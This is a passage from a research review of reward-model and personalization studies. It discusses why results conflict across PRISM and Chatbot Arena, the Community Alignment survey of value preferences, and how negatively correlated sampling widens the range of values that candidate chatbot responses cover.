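Differences in quality and style may also have helped the models. Human raters gave the preferred responses an average helpfulness score of about 4.9 out of 5, and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6. Simple classifiers that saw only style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, picked the intended response 61% to 65% of the time. Style is unlikely to be the main explanation for the reward models' accuracy, though, because the classifiers, unlike the reward models, were trained on the benchmark itself, and paraphrasing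 the responses barely changed the reward models' accuracy.

The researchers also trained personalized models on Arena data and tested them with and without a user profile. Profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an eight-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with a three-billion-parameter one. The smaller shared model without profiles had the highest average accuracy, at about 70%. The larger shared model scored 59% without profiles and 61% with them, so the choice of base model affected accuracy far more than the user profile did.

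### Why the results conflict

The table compares results on real people's choices. Each row uses a different set of comparisons or a different base model, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Study and data | Test people unseen? | How researchers made the pairs | Shared model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | Yes | Usable choices by active participants | 66.6% | 65.4–66.3% |
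| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | Yes | Highest against lowest score | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | Yes | Labelers' original comparisons | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | No, their other choices were in training | Pairs that divided chatbot judges | 64.3% | 62.7–63.1% |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues, PRISM | Unclear | Pairs that divided chatbot judges | 63.3% | 65.3% |
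| Zhang, Lin and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Unclear | Pairs that divided chatbot judges | 67.2% | 72.7% |

Choosing divisive comparisons can't be the whole explanation, because Ryan and colleagues found no reliable gain on the same benchmark where Zhang, Lin and colleagues found one. The baseline probably matters more. Eldagla and colleagues gained about four points on PRISM by improving only the shared part, more than either personalized method gained there in its basic form. When a personalized model also has a better training loss or writes out its reasoning, a two-point gain could easily come from those changes rather than from personalization.

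The best evidence that personal information matters comes from a variant of P-GenRM. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues limited the model to the preferences of similar people, its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. This seems to contradict the finding that a stranger's weights work as well as a person's own.

Both results could be right, because a person's earlier choices may contain information about the conversation as well as the person. PRISM participants often spent several turns on the same topic, and a choice made early in a discussion of free will may indicate what the person wants from the next answer. A similar person's choices lack that context, and fixed personal weights can't use it because they have to fit everything a person asks about. This explanation is weaker for Arena, where only about 15% of the data comes from multi-turn conversations.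 The borrowed criteria may also fit the current prompt poorly, because the model wrote them for someone else's question.

A small experiment by the same researchers avoids some of these problems because the judge stays the same. On a sample of PRISM data, o3 matched 62.4% of people's choices with no information about the person, 63.3% with basic demographics and 64.2% with the person's own statement of what they wanted. When o3 first inferred a persona, it matched 64.0%. The researchers don't report margins of error. Some of the people's statements, such as a request for truthful answers, would also improve predictions for almost anyone.

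Researchers could have one trained model predict each person's choices three times, once with that person's own history, once with a random stranger's history and once with no history. The history should come from different conversations than the test choices, and the model should not have been trained on the people being tested. If a person's own history then gives higher accuracy than a stranger's, people differ in a stable way that the shared model misses.

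## Surveys of preferences that standard comparisons leave out

A reward model may also predict new people's preferences well because the responses it compares don't differ in ways that divide people. Data cleaning removes some contested comparisons, but many are never created, because chatbots write the candidate responses and tend to write similar ones. The main evidence comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025, revised 2026), for which researchers at Meta and elsewhere surveyed 15,000 people and then built the Community Alignment dataset.

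### Two people who agree until the options change

One of the survey's prompts reads, "I'm very tired. Can I skip my exercise today?" Suppose a chatbot writes four responses that all recommend something lighter. Response A suggests a ten-minute walk and explains why, B suggests yoga without a reason, C is vague, and D rambles. Two invented users, Rosa and Daniel, both rank them A, B, C, D. They agree on all six pairs, so a reward model trained on Rosa's choices can predict Daniel's choices perfectly.

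Replacing D with response E lowers the reward model's average accuracy for Rosa and Daniel from 100% to 75%. E tells the user to push through because skipping a day sets a bad precedent, as one of the survey's real responses does. Rosa ranks E first because she believes in discipline, while Daniel ranks it last because he believes in rest. They still agree on the three pairs among A, B and C, but they disagree on all three pairs that include E. On each pair that includes E, the reward model is right about one of them and wrong about the other, whatever score it gives E.

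The reward features described earlier show why the first four responses couldn't reveal this. Suppose each person's score for a response is

w₁ × clarity + w₂ × discipline

If responses A and B are equally strict, the discipline terms cancel in the difference between their scores, so the choice between them tells us nothing about w₂. Rosa's w₂ could be strongly positive and Daniel's strongly negative, and no number of comparisons between equally strict responses would reveal it.

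### The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions

To write responses that differ as E does, the researchers needed values on which people disagree. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived by factor analysis from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying scales that explain why answers to many questions are correlated.

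| Dimension | One end | Other end | Typical survey questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional or secular-rational | Religion, family ties, respect for authority, national pride | Reason, individual choice, openness to social change | How important is God in your life? Is abortion ever justifiable? |
| Survival or self-expression | Economic and physical security, low trust and tolerance | Autonomy, tolerance, the environment, a say in decisions | Can you trust most people? Would you sign a petition? |

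*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the petition and trust questions in its list of items. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that every wave of the survey since the early 1980s has reproduced both dimensions, and that countries' positions relative to one another have stayed remarkably stable.

A scale that separates countries by their views on abortion may not separate individuals by which chatbot responses they prefer, so the Community Alignment researchers ran a pilot with about 200 people in each country. Participants judged prepared responses and also wrote their own. Of the four value dimensions the researchers considered, these two stood out most.

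### What people chose

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching national populations on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for Netflix recommendations or help with stress at work. For each prompt, they chose among four short responses, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default reply. The researchers picked the other three by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one in between. About 70% of the prompts used the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

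A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each dimension, leaving out any prompt where the person picked the default reply. In every country the scores centered near "balanced", but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. Scores were similar across countries, so nearly all the variation was within countries.

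Some of that variation must be noise, because each average covers few choices. Americans picked the default reply 61% of the time. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two dimensions, that leaves fewer than three scored choices per dimension for a typical American. If people made three choices at random, 30% of them would score below 0.2 or above 0.8, and the scores would still center on 0.5. The survey therefore shows that people make different choices when responses differ in values, but not how consistently each person favors one set of values. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of their prompts would help measure that consistency. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the broader question of whether anonymous forced choices in preference data can distinguish lasting disagreement from momentary variation.

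### What models wrote

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, sampling 20 replies per prompt. GPT-4o compared each reply with the balanced response that people had seen and judged which end of the dimension the reply leaned toward. On the hand-labeled responses, its judgments were correct 80% to 91% of the time.

In English, nearly every model's average was both secular-rational and self-expressive. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. This figure describes how much of the human range the models covered, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% would dislike the models' replies.

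Replies in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less uniformly, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values. These models are now old, though newer ones seem to have similar leanings. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that Claude and GPT-5.4 favored individualist answers to almost the same degree, and Gemini somewhat less. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompting models with different occupations shifted their answers, but most stayed on the self-expression side.

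Researchers disagree about how alike models' responses are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and resemble one another even on open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. When two responses to a prompt expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the original study's threshold for similarity. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river.

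Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study had no human responses for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes them and finds that responses from 23 models cluster more tightly than people's in 12 of 13 languages, all but Basque. The Community Alignment survey is more direct evidence about values, because similarly worded responses don't necessarily reflect similar values.

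### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually get candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. Each run is independent of the others. If a model gives a traditional response with probability p, four runs include at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁴

If each response has a 4% chance of expressing traditional values, a set of four has a 15% chance of including at least one that does. This matches the average the researchers measured across models for traditional values. For survival values, the average was 30%. These averages imply that four responses included no traditional one in 85% of cases and no survival-oriented one in 70%, though the researchers' summary gives a range of 60% to 80%. At a 4% chance per response, a labeler would have to read 23 responses to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional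 one. Generating responses with more randomness didn't reliably help, since it varies the words more than the values.

Negatively correlated sampling makes the runs depend on each other, so that including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The researchers did this with a simple instruction:

1. They asked one model to write four responses in a single output, telling it that they should "represent diverse values". They didn't name any values.
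2. The model wrote the responses in order, so each one could depend on those before it.
3. A marker at the start of each response let the researchers split the output into four candidates for a labeler to compare.

Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%. Given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four independent replies with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the negatively correlated set, one reply praised slowing down and another urged the user to spend five minutes on the task.

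### What the added responses make learnable

To test whether this matters for training, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate responses: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one Llama model. GPT-4o then acted as a labeler that always favored one of the four values. If it judged the best candidates equally good, the researchers picked one arbitrarily. A set of near-identical candidates therefore produced labels with little or no information about the value.

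They trained chatbots on these labels with four methods. The table gives results for one, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The figures show how often the judge found the trained eight-billion-parameter model's response closer to the intended value than the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Value to learn | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
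|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases across all methods and both model sizes. Using 21 models instead of one helped a little with traditional and survival values, but far less than changing the instruction did.

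The comparison is stronger evidence that ordinary candidates are weak than that the new ones are strong. The labeler had a clearly defined preference and the same judge graded the results, so confusion about the values can't explain why training on independent samples achieved so little. The gains from negatively correlated samples may be partly superficial. One chatbot trained on them to be secular-rational called itself "a critical thinker", which a judge would easily recognize. For the later dataset, the researchers told the model not to open with phrases that announce a perspective. They also acknowledge that they tested only these two dimensions, although other kinds of preference may matter as much.

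### What high accuracy on new people can mean

Accuracy on unscreened labelers is evidence of shared preferences only if the comparisons could have revealed different ones. A rough calculation shows how much this depends on which responses are compared. Suppose a reward model is 72% accurate for its training labelers, and a group of unscreened labelers has the opposite preference to theirs whenever a traditional response is compared with another kind. Suppose also that no set has more than one traditional response, so when there is one, it appears in three of the set's six pairs.

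With 15% coverage, 7.5% of all pairs include a traditional response. The model's accuracy for the new group falls from 72% to 28% on those pairs, but by only about 3 points overall. With the same people and reward model but 60% coverage, 30% of pairs include one, and the overall drop is about 13 points. In the earlier two-type example, leaving out the contested fifth of the comparisons hides the minority completely.

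Screening can also narrow the range of responses that labelers compare. Most of InstructGPT's training comparisons were between responses from models trained on demonstrations by the screened labelers. If those labelers rarely wrote a certain kind of answer, the models would rarely have produced it, and unscreened labelers judging the outputs would rarely have had the chance to prefer it.

This argument applies more to some kinds of disagreement than to others. The responses in ordinary comparisons already differ in length, in format and in whether they refuse, and Zhang and colleagues found plenty of disagreement about all three. A test on these comparisons can therefore show that new labelers have different tastes in style, but it is much weaker evidence about values that the responses rarely express.

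### Hand-made differences and everyday prompts

The researchers designed the survey to find disagreement. They asked Llama for responses reflecting different perspectives on a value dimension, then kept the sets whose responses were most clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible. This is a good way to test whether people can disagree, but it doesn't measure how often they do in normal use.

The default reply suggests that they may do so less often than the main results imply. It was one of four options, and people chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave people two options at that end. That is reasonable, but many people may have preferred a straightforward answer to one with a deliberate slant. A reward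 model that always scored the default highest would match most first choices in the United States without learning anything about people's values. When the researchers included the default, scores shifted toward self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

Some of the value labels also don't fit their responses well. For a prompt about building muscle, the "survival" response recommends an intense routine that will challenge the user to "survive and thrive in the gym". Someone who picks it may just want a hard workout. The researchers suggest that countries looked so similar because the prompts were everyday and nonpolitical, and participants were judging answers to questions they hadn't asked.

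If most users ask everyday questions and receive ordinary responses, high accuracy on such comparisons is still useful to a developer. But developers use the reward model to train the chatbot, and training can lead the chatbot to produce kinds of responses that were missing from the comparisons. Nobody has checked the reward model's scores for those responses against people's preferences.

### The Community Alignment dataset

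The researchers used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as the 15,000-participant survey. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and a default one. In later turns, they wrote their own prompts and chose among four negatively correlated responses.

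The quality checks were meant to catch carelessness. During training, annotators had to pass attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. Auditors also reviewed their written explanations, and the researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed such checks. The researchers don't mention testing whether annotators shared their preferences. The filters weren't entirely neutral, though, because annotators needed some English and were unusually well educated.

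Eldagla and colleagues found no measurable benefit from personal terms in the English data of a dataset with more varied responses and no agreement screen, where personal differences should be easier to find. This is the most serious problem for the argument that missing responses hide stable disagreements. One possible explanation is that people's preferences depend on the subject, which fixed personal weights can't represent. The instruction to "represent diverse values" also lets the responses differ in a new way for every prompt, which leaves few repeated contrasts for learning a person's taste. Alternatively, much of the variation in the survey may have been noise.

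In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) offer limited evidence of group differences. They trained a small chatbot on Community Alignment and another on PRISM, then measured how much more probable each one made the responses people preferred than those they rejected. This margin varied considerably by education, and groups with little data tended to have below-average margins. But they tested only 425 comparisons per dataset, so some groups must have been tiny. A lower margin also doesn't mean that a group preferred the opposite response, because its members may have judged harder comparisons.

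Community Alignment could support a more direct test. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. That is enough for the split described earlier, which uses half of the annotators to identify the contested items and the other half to test the reward model.
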